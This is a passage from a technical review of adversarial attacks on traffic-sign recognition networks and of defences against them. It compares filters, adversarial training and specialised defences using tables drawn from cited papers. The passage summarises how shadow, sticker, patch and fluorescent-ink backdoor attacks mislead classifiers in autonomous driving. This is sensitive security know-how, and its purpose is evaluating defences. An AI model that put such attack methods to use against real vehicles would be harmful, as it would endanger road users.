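Histogram equalisation replaces a pixel's brightness with its rank, the share of pixels in the image that are no brighter. If a shadow covered the entire image evenly, the ranks would stay the same and equalisation would undo the shadow. But if a shadow covers half of a plain surface, with a brightness of 43 in the shaded half and 100 in the lit half, equalisation changes these values to 50% and 100% of full brightness, so the shadow's edge is still visible.

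The contrast-limited form of histogram equalisation that MohajerAnsari and colleagues cite works on small tiles of the image. It can brighten a tile that lies wholly in shadow, but it cannot remove the shadow's border where it crosses other tiles. The brightening may be why histogram equalisation helped under shadows more often than any other filter in their comparison, although many of those figures are doubtful.

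All this explains why most filters don't remove a shadow, but not why they make the result worse than no filter. On ResNet-18, JPEG compression reduced accuracy far more under shadows than on clean German signs. One possible reason is that a shadow also reduces the contrast of the symbol beneath it. Suppose an edge in a digit has a strength of 60 and JPEG rounds strengths to the nearest multiple of 80. In full light, JPEG rounds the edge up to 80, but in shadow the strength falls to about 26, which JPEG rounds to zero, deleting the edge. Bit-depth reduction can erase a symbol in a similar way. A symbol of brightness 40 on a background of 70 stays visible in full light, but a shadow lowers these values to 17 and 30, which the filter rounds to the same level.

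Alternatively, the shadow may bring the network so close to an error that any further disturbance causes one. A researcher could test between these explanations by filtering the clean sign first and adding the shadow afterwards, so that the filter never acts on weakened contrast. If accuracy then fell just as far, the lost contrast would not be the main cause. No published study of traffic signs appears to have tried this.

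### The evidence from ordinary photographs

The best-known evidence for the frequency explanation doesn't involve signs. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained several versions of a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. One version learned from images with random noise added. Another received every image through a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, in both training and testing. They tested each version on 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. The table gives some of the average accuracies in per cent.

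| Test images | No defence | Noise in training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise (random grain) | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 89.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 |
| Changed contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 |
| Changed brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 90.0 |

Training with noise raised accuracy by almost 25 percentage points on grainy images but lowered it by 25 points when the contrast changed. The low-pass filter also lowered accuracy in fog and under changed contrast, even though its network had been trained on filtered images. The sign networks in the nine-defence comparison were not trained on filtered images, so retraining might reduce their losses under shadows. The result for photographs suggests that some losses would remain.

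To test the mechanism more directly, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to the images and recorded how often each network made mistakes. Noise training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. This fits the idea that the network had learned to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog disturbed.

The explanation also fails to account for some of the team's own data. They trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Its accuracy under the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for ordinary training, though it should have coped well if only frequency mattered. The spatial arrangement of an alteration therefore matters too, and a sharp-edged triangle is arranged differently from fog. AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of image changes during training, raised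 accuracy on both grain and fog, so the losses weren't inevitable.

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers had wrongly inferred from the early success of JPEG compression and blurring that attacks consist of high-frequency noise. They found that the attacks most harmful to an ordinary network lay at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but at low to middle frequencies on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet.

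The filter's effect also depends on the network. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that a network's sensitivity to particular frequencies depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. This could explain why the same filter helped one backbone and hurt another on traffic signs, or why its effect reversed between GTSRB and LISA. To confirm this, someone would have to measure the frequency sensitivities of those sign networks and check whether they predict the gains and losses.

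### Blurring inside the network

Raju and Lipasti (2019) applied the idea to sticker attacks in *BlurNet*. They found no clear difference between the frequencies in a clean stop sign and those in one carrying RP2 stickers, but a difference appeared after the network's first layer. This layer produces feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly each part of the image matches a simple local pattern. The feature maps had sharp spikes around the stickers, so they blurred the feature maps instead of the image.

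They tested both options on 40 images of stop signs from the original RP2 work, with stickers computed against the undefended LISA network.

| Blur | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 |
| Image, 3×3 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Image, 5×5 | 100 | 67.5 |
| Feature maps, 3×3 | 100 | 65 |
| Feature maps, 5×5 | 87.5 | 17.5 |

Each image accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the small blur on the image stopped the attack on only one sign. The large blur on the feature maps was far more effective, but it made the network misread five of the 40 clean signs. These results come from one class of sign and a very small network, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how a modern backbone would perform, but the difference between blurring the image and blurring the feature maps is large enough to take seriously.

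Raju and Lipasti next trained networks to produce smooth feature maps. The most robust version penalised differences between neighbouring values. Even an attacker with the full network succeeded no more than 17.5% of the time for any target class. The defence lowered clean accuracy on the whole test set from 91% to 85.6%. Stickers restricted to low frequencies were much more successful against one of the other versions, which shows that attackers can adapt to a filter. Attacks that could slightly change every pixel of the image succeeded 100% of the time against every version. Raju and Lipasti concluded that a defence has to suit a particular class of attack.

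Their study came before the shadow attack, so it includes no shadows. A shadow's edge should also cause spikes in the feature maps, which blurring would soften. But blurring would not restore the weak responses inside the dark area, so the defence would probably help less than it does against stickers.

### Stickers are often coarse too

An attack that has to work on a road can't depend on details that a camera loses at a distance. RP2 averages over many distances, and when Zhong and colleagues searched for shadows to cast on real signs, they tested each candidate on images with random downsampling and motion blur. Both methods favour alterations that survive a loss of fine detail, which JPEG and median filtering also cause.

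Stickers can be large. The physical test by MohajerAnsari and colleagues used two horizontal bars covering about 19% of a speed-limit sign. A 3×3 median filter would leave bars that size in place unless the sign was only a few pixels tall.

The results for median filtering fit this objection. It lowered both ResNets' accuracy under RP2 on both datasets. If the stickers had worked through fine detail, it should have helped the ResNets on German signs, as JPEG did. There is also no evidence of a benefit hidden by the greater damage that median filtering may do to the sign. On the German signs, the filter reduced both networks' accuracy more under RP2 than on clean images.

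JPEG may have helped for other reasons, which don't require the whole sticker to be high-frequency noise. It usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, so it could weaken a coloured pattern more than a black-and-white one. It might also disrupt a pattern precisely tuned to GTSRB-CNN.

Newer attacks on signs also suggest that filters have little effect on coarse patterns. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes generated pictures that a detector takes for a stop sign but most people do not. Strong filtering stopped some of these attacks, but bit-depth reduction didn't help. The detector seems to have relied on large features, as the attack's success rate was 62% when the pictures were generated without the sign's shape and 82% when they were generated without its text.

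*FIGhost* (2025) tested JPEG compression against a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker plants through manipulated training images. In this attack, fluorescent ink on a sign makes the model misread it. The researchers compressed all the images, including those for training, and the attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time on four models. They think it survived because the trigger doesn't depend on tiny changes to pixels. The result fits that explanation, but they didn't test it by comparing the ink with a finer trigger.

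Explanations for single filters often have even less evidence behind them. In their earlier paper, MohajerAnsari and colleagues write that the filters fail against shadows because bit-depth reduction distorts the colours that distinguish signs and histogram equalisation exaggerates halos. Yet in the same paper's results, both filters slightly raised the accuracy of ViT-small, one of the two networks, under shadows. The proposed harms may be real, but they can't explain a general failure against shadows.

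A researcher could test the explanation directly with fairly little work by subtracting the clean image from the attacked one, splitting the difference into low and high frequencies, and adding each part to the clean sign separately. If the high-frequency part of a sticker caused few errors on its own, and the low-frequency part caused nearly as many as the whole sticker, then JPEG could not be helping mainly by removing fine detail. Repeating the test with shadows, and on each backbone, would show whether the explanation can predict which filter will help.

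## Why does training against one attack not protect against another?

A filter processes every image the same way, whereas in adversarial training the developer chooses which alterations the network trains on. This defence has held up better than most others, many of which failed against stronger attacks. But the training penalises only mistakes on the chosen alterations. In most research, these are faint noise spread over the whole image, not stickers or shadows.

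### What the network learns to withstand

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write the objective of adversarial training as

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ is a training image and $y_i$ is its correct class. The loss $\ell$ is large when the network gives the correct class a low score, and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed alterations. The inner maximisation is a search for the alteration in $\Delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

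Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD), alters the image in small steps that raise the loss and moves the result back into $\Delta$ whenever a step leaves it. If PGD finds only weak attacks, the network trains only on those and may fail against stronger attacks in $\Delta$.

Most studies define $\Delta$ by the size of the alteration. Treat $\delta$ as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, on a scale where full brightness is 1. Three measures of its size are common:

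$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_j |\delta_j|.$$

All alterations up to a chosen size $\varepsilon$ form a "ball" around the image. In an L-infinity ball, the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. An L2 ball limits the sum of the squared changes, so a few values can change more if the others change less. An L1 ball limits the total change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels.

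The table compares three alterations of a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values. The noise changes every value by 8 of 255 brightness levels, a common limit in this research. The sticker covers 7×7 pixels and changes each value there by half the full range. The shadow covers half the image and lowers its brightness from level 100 to level 43.

| Alteration | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
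| Noise on every value | 0.03 | 1.7 | 96 |
| Small sticker | 0.50 | 6.1 | 74 |
| Shadow over half the image | 0.22 | 8.8 | 343 |

The sticker's largest change is about 16 times the noise limit, so the sticker lies far outside the L-infinity ball, even though its total change is smaller than the noise's. The shadow is larger than the noise on all three measures.

Enlarging the ball until it contains the sticker doesn't work. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the attacker could turn every sign into the same flat grey, and no network could tell the signs apart. Training breaks down well before that point. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019), a sign network's accuracy on clean signs fell to 65.6% when it was trained against noise of up to 32 levels ($\varepsilon = 0.125$).

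### Networks trained on noise, tested on stickers

Wu and colleagues used the small LISA-CNN network on 16 classes of American signs. Without a defence, it classified 98.69% of 1,148 validation images correctly. For the sticker test, they digitally simulated stickers on 40 stop signs, inside the same mask that RP2 uses. They computed the attack against each defended network, with up to 1,000 search steps, and counted it as successful if the network gave any wrong answer.

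Most versions of noise-based adversarial training did barely better than no defence. The best version, which raised the noise limit in stages from 4 to 16 levels, classified 42.5% of the stop signs correctly under the strongest attack, compared with 25% for the undefended network, a gain of seven signs. Randomised smoothing did better, at 62.5%. This is a fairer test of smoothing than the nine-defence comparison by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, because here the network had also trained on noisy images.

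An appendix to the paper suggests that these poor results arose because resistance to noise helped little against stickers, not because the networks failed to learn it. Under noise of 8 levels, the undefended network classified 24.7% of the validation images correctly, compared with 86.8% for the network with the staged training. Smoothing also worked against the kind of noise it suits. Under an L2 attack of size 1, it raised accuracy from 25.8% to 55.7% with the noise setting that did best against stickers, and to 76.1% with a stronger noise setting.

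Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the noise in $\Delta$ with something closer to a sticker. Their method, Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), trains on images with a rectangle covering about 5% of the area. For each image, DOA first moves a plain grey rectangle around to find the position that raises the loss most, then uses PGD to choose the colours inside it. A faster variant checks only ten promising positions.

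The next table compares the two kinds of training. It uses the DOA networks that the team tested against both noise and stickers. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Clean signs, 16 classes | Noise of 8 levels, 16 classes | Stickers, 40 stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Noise | 97.0 | 86.8 | 42.5 |
| Rectangles, full search | 92.9 | 42.8 | 88.5 |
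| Rectangles, fast search | 95.6 | 46.9 | 81.5 |

Each kind of training worked best against its own attack and gave some protection against the other. The paper calls DOA "largely unhelpful" against noise. That is accurate for its face recognition experiments but understates the benefit for signs, where DOA raised accuracy under moderate noise by about 20 percentage points. At 16 levels of noise, however, the benefit almost disappeared. The undefended network classified 5.1% of the signs correctly, and no DOA network reached 8%.

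The best DOA network, which used slightly fewer search steps in training than those in the table, classified 90.5% of the stop signs correctly under the strongest sticker attack, but its clean accuracy was only 92.5%. The paper's main text gives two figures close together, robust accuracy above 90% and about 95% accuracy on the full task, but no single network achieved both. The network with 95.8% clean accuracy reached 84% under stickers. All the networks still recognised every unaltered stop sign, so the losses in clean accuracy were in other classes.

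The 90.5% figure is also the best result from 16 settings that the team tried on the same 40 signs. The other results ranged from 71% to 88.5%, and the median of all 16 was 81.5%, so someone who chose a setting in advance should expect a result nearer the median. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact figure, since even the worst DOA setting beat the best smoothing result.

Training against one attack can also make a network more vulnerable to another. In the face recognition experiments, when a patch covered 5% of the image, the undefended network was 80.7% accurate, the noise-trained network 48.3% and the smoothed one 62.0%. On clean images, both defended networks were within about 5 percentage points of the undefended one, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain most of the gap. Once the patch covered 15% or more of the image, both defences mostly helped. On traffic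 signs, the same staged noise training helped at every patch size, and no one has explained why the results for faces and signs differ.

### How far does training on rectangles carry over?

Moving a patch can be enough to fool a network trained on patches. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained several networks on German signs with an 8×8-pixel patch, about 6% of the image. They then let the attacker choose the patch's content and position, and counted an image as correct only if all 33 attempts to fool the network failed.

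| Patches in training | Accuracy (%), patch near the corner | Accuracy (%), patch at its most harmful position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 1.2 |
| Random colours, random position | 93.3 | 20.1 |
| Computed colours, same corner position | 97.0 | 6.1 |
| Computed colours, random position | 96.6 | 83.6 |
| Computed colours, search over positions | 96.9 | 89.6 |

The network trained with the patch always in one corner learned almost nothing about patches elsewhere. It did worse against movable patches than a network trained on randomly placed patches of random colours. Protection very closely matched the set of alterations used in training, even though every network in the table was attacked with the same small square of arbitrary colours.

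Rao and colleagues found no loss of clean accuracy. Their best network misclassified 2.4% of clean signs, compared with 2.7% for ordinary training. However, they kept the patches off the central 10×10 pixels, and half of every training batch was clean images. The centre usually holds part of the symbol, and they report that covering it markedly reduced accuracy. Wu and colleagues let the rectangle go anywhere and lost 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy on clean signs. The results on German signs are therefore weak evidence of how training would work against a sticker placed across the digits of a speed limit.

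Wu and colleagues found that DOA also remained effective against some other shapes: a group of triangles and a circle, one larger triangle, and a heart. The larger triangle has roughly the outline of an artificial shadow, but the attacker could fill it with any colours and could not move it. In a shadow attack, the colours are nearly fixed and the attacker searches only for a position.

No published study appears to have tested a rectangle-trained sign network against shadows or light spots. The training objective suggests that the protection would be modest. Training should help against a shadow small enough to fit inside the training rectangle, because that shadow is one of the fillings the search could have chosen. A shadow over half a sign covers about ten times the rectangle's area and changes the rim, the background and the symbol together. Still, a network that can't rely on any one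 small region has to use evidence from the whole sign, and some of that evidence may lie outside the shadow. The test would take little work, because the code for DOA and for the shadow attack's simple darkening formula is already published.

Training against the right attack doesn't guarantee protection either. Wang and colleagues report that simple adversarial training on shadows reached only 25% robust accuracy on GTSRB and 40% on LISA.

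### Can two kinds of robustness exclude each other?

The experiments leave open whether a better training method could produce one network that resists everything. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that for at least one simple task it could not. The task has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, which are equally common. Each example consists of one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

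$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The strong feature usually equals the correct answer. Each weak feature is a random number whose average is shifted very slightly, by $\eta$, towards the correct answer. A single weak feature is almost useless, but many of them together are good evidence.

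Whether a feature is robust depends on the attack. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.02. For class $+1$, their sum is 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum gives the right answer 97.7% of the time. An L-infinity attacker who may shift every feature by 0.04 can move the average sum to −200, and the same rule is then right only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature survives this attack, because a shift of 0.04 can't turn $+1$ into $-1$. An L1 attacker whose changes may total at most 2 can turn the strong feature from $+1$ into $-1$, but can lower the average sum of the weak features only from 200 to 198.

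The theorem also shows that combining both kinds of evidence can't protect a classifier against both attacks. Under the L-infinity attack, an example of class $+1$ has a strong feature typical of $+1$ and weak features typical of $-1$. Under the L1 attack, an example of class $-1$ has the same mixture. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so any answer it gives is wrong for one of them.

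In symbols, let $a$ be the probability that the classifier answers $+1$ when the strong feature points to $+1$ and the weak ones to $-1$, and let $b$ be the probability that it answers $+1$ in the reverse case. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

$$A_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b), \qquad A_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + b - a), \qquad A_\infty + A_1 = 1.$$

The budgets may allow worse attacks than these two, so the average robust accuracy is at most 50%, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer. The proof applies to any classifier, so a larger network or more training data would not raise this limit.

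Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for L-infinity noise combined with small rotations and shifts. In that version, the attacker hides the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones.

The theorem concerns an artificial distribution that is much simpler than real data. Its result also depends on the size of the attacks. If the L1 attacker's budget were below 1, the strong feature could never change sign, and a classifier that used only this feature would withstand both attacks with accuracy $p_0$. The result would also fail if the examples contained a third kind of evidence that neither attack could alter. A real sign may well have such evidence, for instance in its outer shape, colours and symbol taken together. People read shadowed and stickered signs without much trouble, so under the attacks that matter here, the images must still contain enough information to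 identify the sign.

The theorem does not apply directly to shadows, because their changes are far too large for its small L-infinity ball and follow a rigid pattern. Shadows resemble the L-infinity attack only in that they change many pixels, while stickers, which change few, are closer to the L1 attack. The theorem still suggests how a conflict can arise. Training against noise pushes a network towards a few strong cues, and a sticker can destroy a strong cue. Nobody has shown that sign networks lose robustness in this way.

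### Training on several attacks at once

A developer who expects several attacks can put all of them into training. For each image $x_i$, let $\delta_{i,k}$ be the alteration that attack $k$ finds, out of $n$ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh compare two ways to combine them:

$$\text{average:} \quad \min_\theta \sum_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_{i,k}), y_i\big), \qquad \text{maximum:} \quad \min_\theta \sum_i \max_{k}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_{i,k}), y_i\big).$$

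If an image has a loss of 2.0 with a sticker and 0.4 with a shadow, the average strategy trains on both versions and the maximum strategy only on the sticker. The average loss can therefore fall because the network gets better at resisting an attack it already handled well. The maximum strategy always trains on the attack with the highest loss for each image, but it depends on the searches for each attack being equally good, since a poor search makes its attack look harmless. Both strategies run every attack on every image, so training takes more compute as the number of attacks grows.

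The table shows their percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10, the set of tiny photographs. The last column, per-image worst-case accuracy, counts an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under both attacks.

| Attacks in training | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
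| Average of the two | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Maximum of the two | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Joint training gave the best overall protection, but its accuracy under each attack was about 4 to 5 percentage points lower than that of a network trained on that attack alone. Protection carried over much better from L1 attacks to L-infinity noise than the other way. Training on L1 attacks raised accuracy under L-infinity noise from zero to 53.4%, while training on L-infinity noise gave only 16.4% under L1 attacks. In the theorem, protection against one attack rules out protection against the other, but this was not the case on these photographs.

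Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they had enough capacity to fit both attacks and lost accuracy only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they couldn't learn features that resist both attacks. If that is right, joint training might be harder on GTSRB than you would expect from the size of its training set, because many of the images show the same physical signs.

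Joint training did much worse on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that networks classify almost perfectly. Networks trained and tested on a single attack type reached 91.1% accuracy for L-infinity, 78.5% for L1 and 71.8% for L2. The best network trained on all three types classified only 52.4% of the images correctly under every attack.

Part of the problem was gradient masking, in which a network becomes hard to attack with gradient-based methods without becoming robust. The L-infinity network had learned to ignore any pixel below a brightness threshold. Small changes below the threshold don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based search no direction. Under L1 attacks, the network's accuracy was 66.9% against a gradient-based search but 15.0% against a search that needed no gradients. The jointly trained networks had also learned to ignore pixels below a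 threshold. A sign defence with a thresholding step could look strong for the same reason, so testing it only with gradient-based attacks would not be enough.

Maini and colleagues changed the search. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), tries one small step for each type of attack, keeps whichever raises the loss most, and repeats from the new position. A single alteration can therefore begin as L1 noise and continue as L-infinity noise. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly under all of the L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks.

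| Training strategy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 42.1 | 34.9 |
| Average | 34.9 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 58.4 | 47.0 |

The average and maximum strategies each beat the other on one of the two datasets, so neither is a safe default. MSD was best on both and less sensitive to its settings. On MNIST, around 40% of MSD training runs exceeded 50% accuracy, whereas only 10% of runs with the maximum strategy exceeded 40%. The CIFAR-10 figures are lower than those in Tramèr and Boneh's experiment mainly because the attacks were stronger and there were three of them, so the two tables can't be used to judge which team's method was better.

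Later work has refined these strategies. *S2O* (2026) extends an existing method for several norms with a term based on the statistics of the network's weights, and reports the best per-image worst-case accuracy so far on CIFAR-10. *Generalist++* (2025), which compares itself with MSD and two successors, E-AT and RAMP, defines "union" accuracy differently, as the average over two attacks. A network with 70% accuracy under one attack and 30% under another scores 50% on this definition, but at most 30% on the one that Maini and colleagues use. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a public ranking of defences against several attacks, found decent average results but much weaker worst cases.

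All these methods protect against attacks the developer has listed. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested defences for ImageNet classifiers on attacks not used in training and found little robustness.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) comes closest to comparing noise with shadows and light. It covers 21 attacks, including "semantic" attacks, which change an image in visible, often natural-looking ways instead of adding faint noise. The researchers briefly trained a network on one attack after another and recorded how its accuracy under each of the others changed. Training on bounded noise helped against most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks weakened the network against noise. The changes over all pairs added up to a small net loss in accuracy.

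If signs behave in the same way, noise training could help against shadows even though a shadow lies outside the noise ball. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' earlier paper reported gains under shadows from adversarial training, which fits this if the training used bounded noise, as is usual. Training may therefore help against an attack it didn't cover, but it doesn't guarantee protection.

Attacks can also occur together, for example when a shadow falls on a sign that already carries a sticker. Tramèr and Boneh tested their jointly trained networks on mixtures of L-infinity noise and rotation, each at reduced strength. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one of the two and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L-infinity and L1 noise lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. A sticker and a shadow differ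 at least as much as noise and rotation do, so a network trained on each separately could still fail when both are present.

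## What do defences built for one kind of attack gain and give up?

A shadow darkens part of a sign but leaves the outlines in that part intact, and a sticker covers only a limited area. Defences that exploit such facts can do far better against their target attack than general-purpose ones. The reported gains for some are 50 percentage points or more, far above any in the nine-defence comparison by MohajerAnsari and colleagues. Few teams have tested specialised defences on anything except their target attack, so it is harder to establish what these defences give up.

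### Outlines that survive a shadow

The fourth input channel that Wang and colleagues add to the colour image holds, in one version, a threshold map. It turns each pixel white or black by comparing its brightness $s$ with a weighted average $T$ of the 3×3 pixels around it:

$$b(i,j) = \begin{cases} 255 & \text{if } s(i,j) > T(i,j) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A shadow multiplies the brightness of every pixel in a region by $k$. Away from the region's border, it also multiplies the local average by $k$. Since $ks > kT$ exactly when $s > T$, the map inside the shadow stays the same however dark the shadow is. This is only approximately true of ordinary brightness values, because the attack scales lightness in the LAB colour space. Only pixels next to the border can change. If a straight shadow edge crosses an image of 32 by 32 pixels, about 64 of the 1,024 pixels are next to the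 border.

The other version uses an edge map, which marks places where brightness changes sharply. The edge detector applies the same two cut-offs across the whole image. If the median brightness is 100, it discards changes weaker than 67, keeps those stronger than 133, and keeps those in between only if they connect to a strong edge. An average shadow lowers an edge of strength 150 to about 65, so the edge can vanish from the map. Wang and colleagues therefore expected edge maps to do worse than threshold maps under dark shadows.

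They trained GTSRB-CNN with each map on clean and shadowed signs, some of which were also rotated, sheared or shifted. They then searched for shadows that would fool the trained network. The table gives the average accuracy under shadows over five runs, in per cent.

| Defence | Dark shadow ($k = 0.20$) | Average shadow ($k = 0.43$) | Weak shadow ($k = 0.70$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 9.5 | 33.3 |
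| Shadow training only | 15.9 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
| With threshold map | 73.8 | 76.6 | 78.6 |
| With edge map | 75.4 | 78.0 | 85.5 |

As expected, the edge map was more sensitive to the shadow's darkness, but it still beat the threshold map at every strength tested. Clean accuracy was 98%, about one point below the undefended network, which is a small loss compared with the gain of 68.5 points.

It's less clear how much of the gain comes from the map. The row for shadow training shows the simpler procedure of Zhong and colleagues, and the rotated and sheared training images may account for part of the difference. Training a network on the same images without the fourth channel would settle this.

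### Robust, or only hard to attack?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence involves gradient masking, because a threshold map jumps straight from 0 to 255. But the shadow attack relies on the network's scores, so missing gradients can't directly explain the 78%.

The edge map may still make the search less efficient. The attack sent the network an average of 126 queries after plain shadow training and 456 with the edge map. Harmful shadows could be rarer with the map, or they could just be harder for this search to find. Running the search for much longer, from many starting points, would help show which.

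In a later workshop version of the paper, Wang and colleagues tested the same networks against faint noise. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel value once, by the same amount, in the direction that raises the loss. In these tests the shift was 0.007, which is less than two brightness levels out of 255. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

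| Defence | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 2.4 |
| Shadow training only | 85.3 | 16.9 |
| With threshold map | 90.2 | 23.2 |
| With edge map | 91.5 | 20.4 |

The team labelled these figures as attack success rates, but they must be accuracies. If they were success rates, the defence would have made the network far easier to fool, yet the team's discussion treats the results as evidence of robustness.

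Most of the gain under FGSM came from training on shadows. The edge map added only 6 points, so gradient masking by the map can explain only a small part of the gain. The Carlini-Wagner result is more doubtful. That attack usually has no limit on the size of the alteration, and a large enough alteration can turn any sign into another, so accuracy above zero means that the search failed to find one. Wang and colleagues present the attack as a test without gradients, but it normally uses them, so it can't rule out gradient masking.

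The result of such a test also depends on whether the edge map is recomputed after the attack. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) had already combined images of German signs with edge maps and tested the networks against faint noise, and one variant recomputed the edges after the attack. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed theirs. A stronger test would recompute the map at every step of the attack and estimate gradients using a smooth approximation of the threshold.

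They also calculated how much noise would allow changes as large as an average shadow makes. FGSM with that much noise destroyed the image, so they left the test out.

Neither version of the paper gives results for stickers or light patches. The maps offer no obvious protection against a sticker, because its border is as sharp as the outline of a digit and would appear just as clearly in the map. A light patch should do little harm as long as it only scales brightness. But if it doubles a background brightness of 200 and a symbol brightness of 130, both reach the maximum of 255, and the outline disappears from the image and the map.

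### Repairing a sign from several views

SafeSign, which Cao, Yuan and colleagues describe in *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition*, leaves the classifier alone and puts a repair network in front of it. To train this network, the team needed many damaged signs. They had a generator $G$ produce alterations that fool the classifier, and limited each one to certain blocks of the image with a mask $B$:

$$x' = x + G(x) \odot B.$$

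The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The generator's objective has a second term that rewards variety, because without it the generator kept producing similar patterns. The repair network then takes several altered images of a sign, assigns relative weights to the images and their colour channels, and outputs a single image for the classifier.

The test covered infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projected graffiti, with 3,000 images for each attack. Averaged over three recognition models, accuracy after repair was 94.7%, which Cao and colleagues describe as an improvement of 54.8%. The paper doesn't make clear whether they mean percentage points, which would put accuracy before repair at 39.9%, or a relative increase, which would put it at 61.2%. Percentage points seem more likely, since the team also uses the per cent sign for small gaps between two accuracies.

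Sending unaltered signs through the repair network reportedly changed accuracy by less than 0.5% on average, and accuracy on repaired signs came within about 1.4% of accuracy on unaltered ones.

The main result is hard to transfer to a car because of how Cao and colleagues chose the images for each input. SafeSign's accuracy levelled off at about six images per input, and they drew these at random from all images of the same sign type. The six images may therefore show different physical signs in different light, each sign with its own alteration. In a car, six successive frames show the same sign with the same patch in roughly the same place, so a part that is unreadable in one frame is probably unreadable in the next.

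A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the classifier reads each altered image correctly 39.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads at least one of six correctly is

$$1 - (1 - 0.399)^6 \approx 95\%.$$

SafeSign can't identify the reliable view in advance, so this test doesn't predict its accuracy. But six independent views contain far more information than six frames with the same patch. Repeating the test on GTSRB's tracks, each of which shows a single physical sign, would match driving much more closely.

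The network may also be learning something other than how to repair signs. Its training objective rewards output that the classifier labels correctly, whether or not it resembles the original sign. The network could therefore learn to recognise the sign itself and draw an image that is easy to classify. That would still be useful, but it would make the repair network a second classifier with its own weaknesses. The attacks in the test targeted the recognition models, apparently without taking the repair network into account, so they did not explore those weaknesses.

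Cao and colleagues also compared SafeSign with adversarial training. Classifiers trained on only one of the four light attacks did noticeably worse than SafeSign across all four. Training on all four together still left accuracy 13.8% lower than SafeSign's on average. If the retrained classifiers received one image at a time, as classifiers normally do, part of that gap comes from SafeSign having six views.

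SafeSign may well help against printed stickers, but the team didn't test this. The formula for its training images has the same form as the one for RP2, and the generator can choose any colours. In that respect, the training images resemble stickers more than shadows.

### Finding the sticker and covering it

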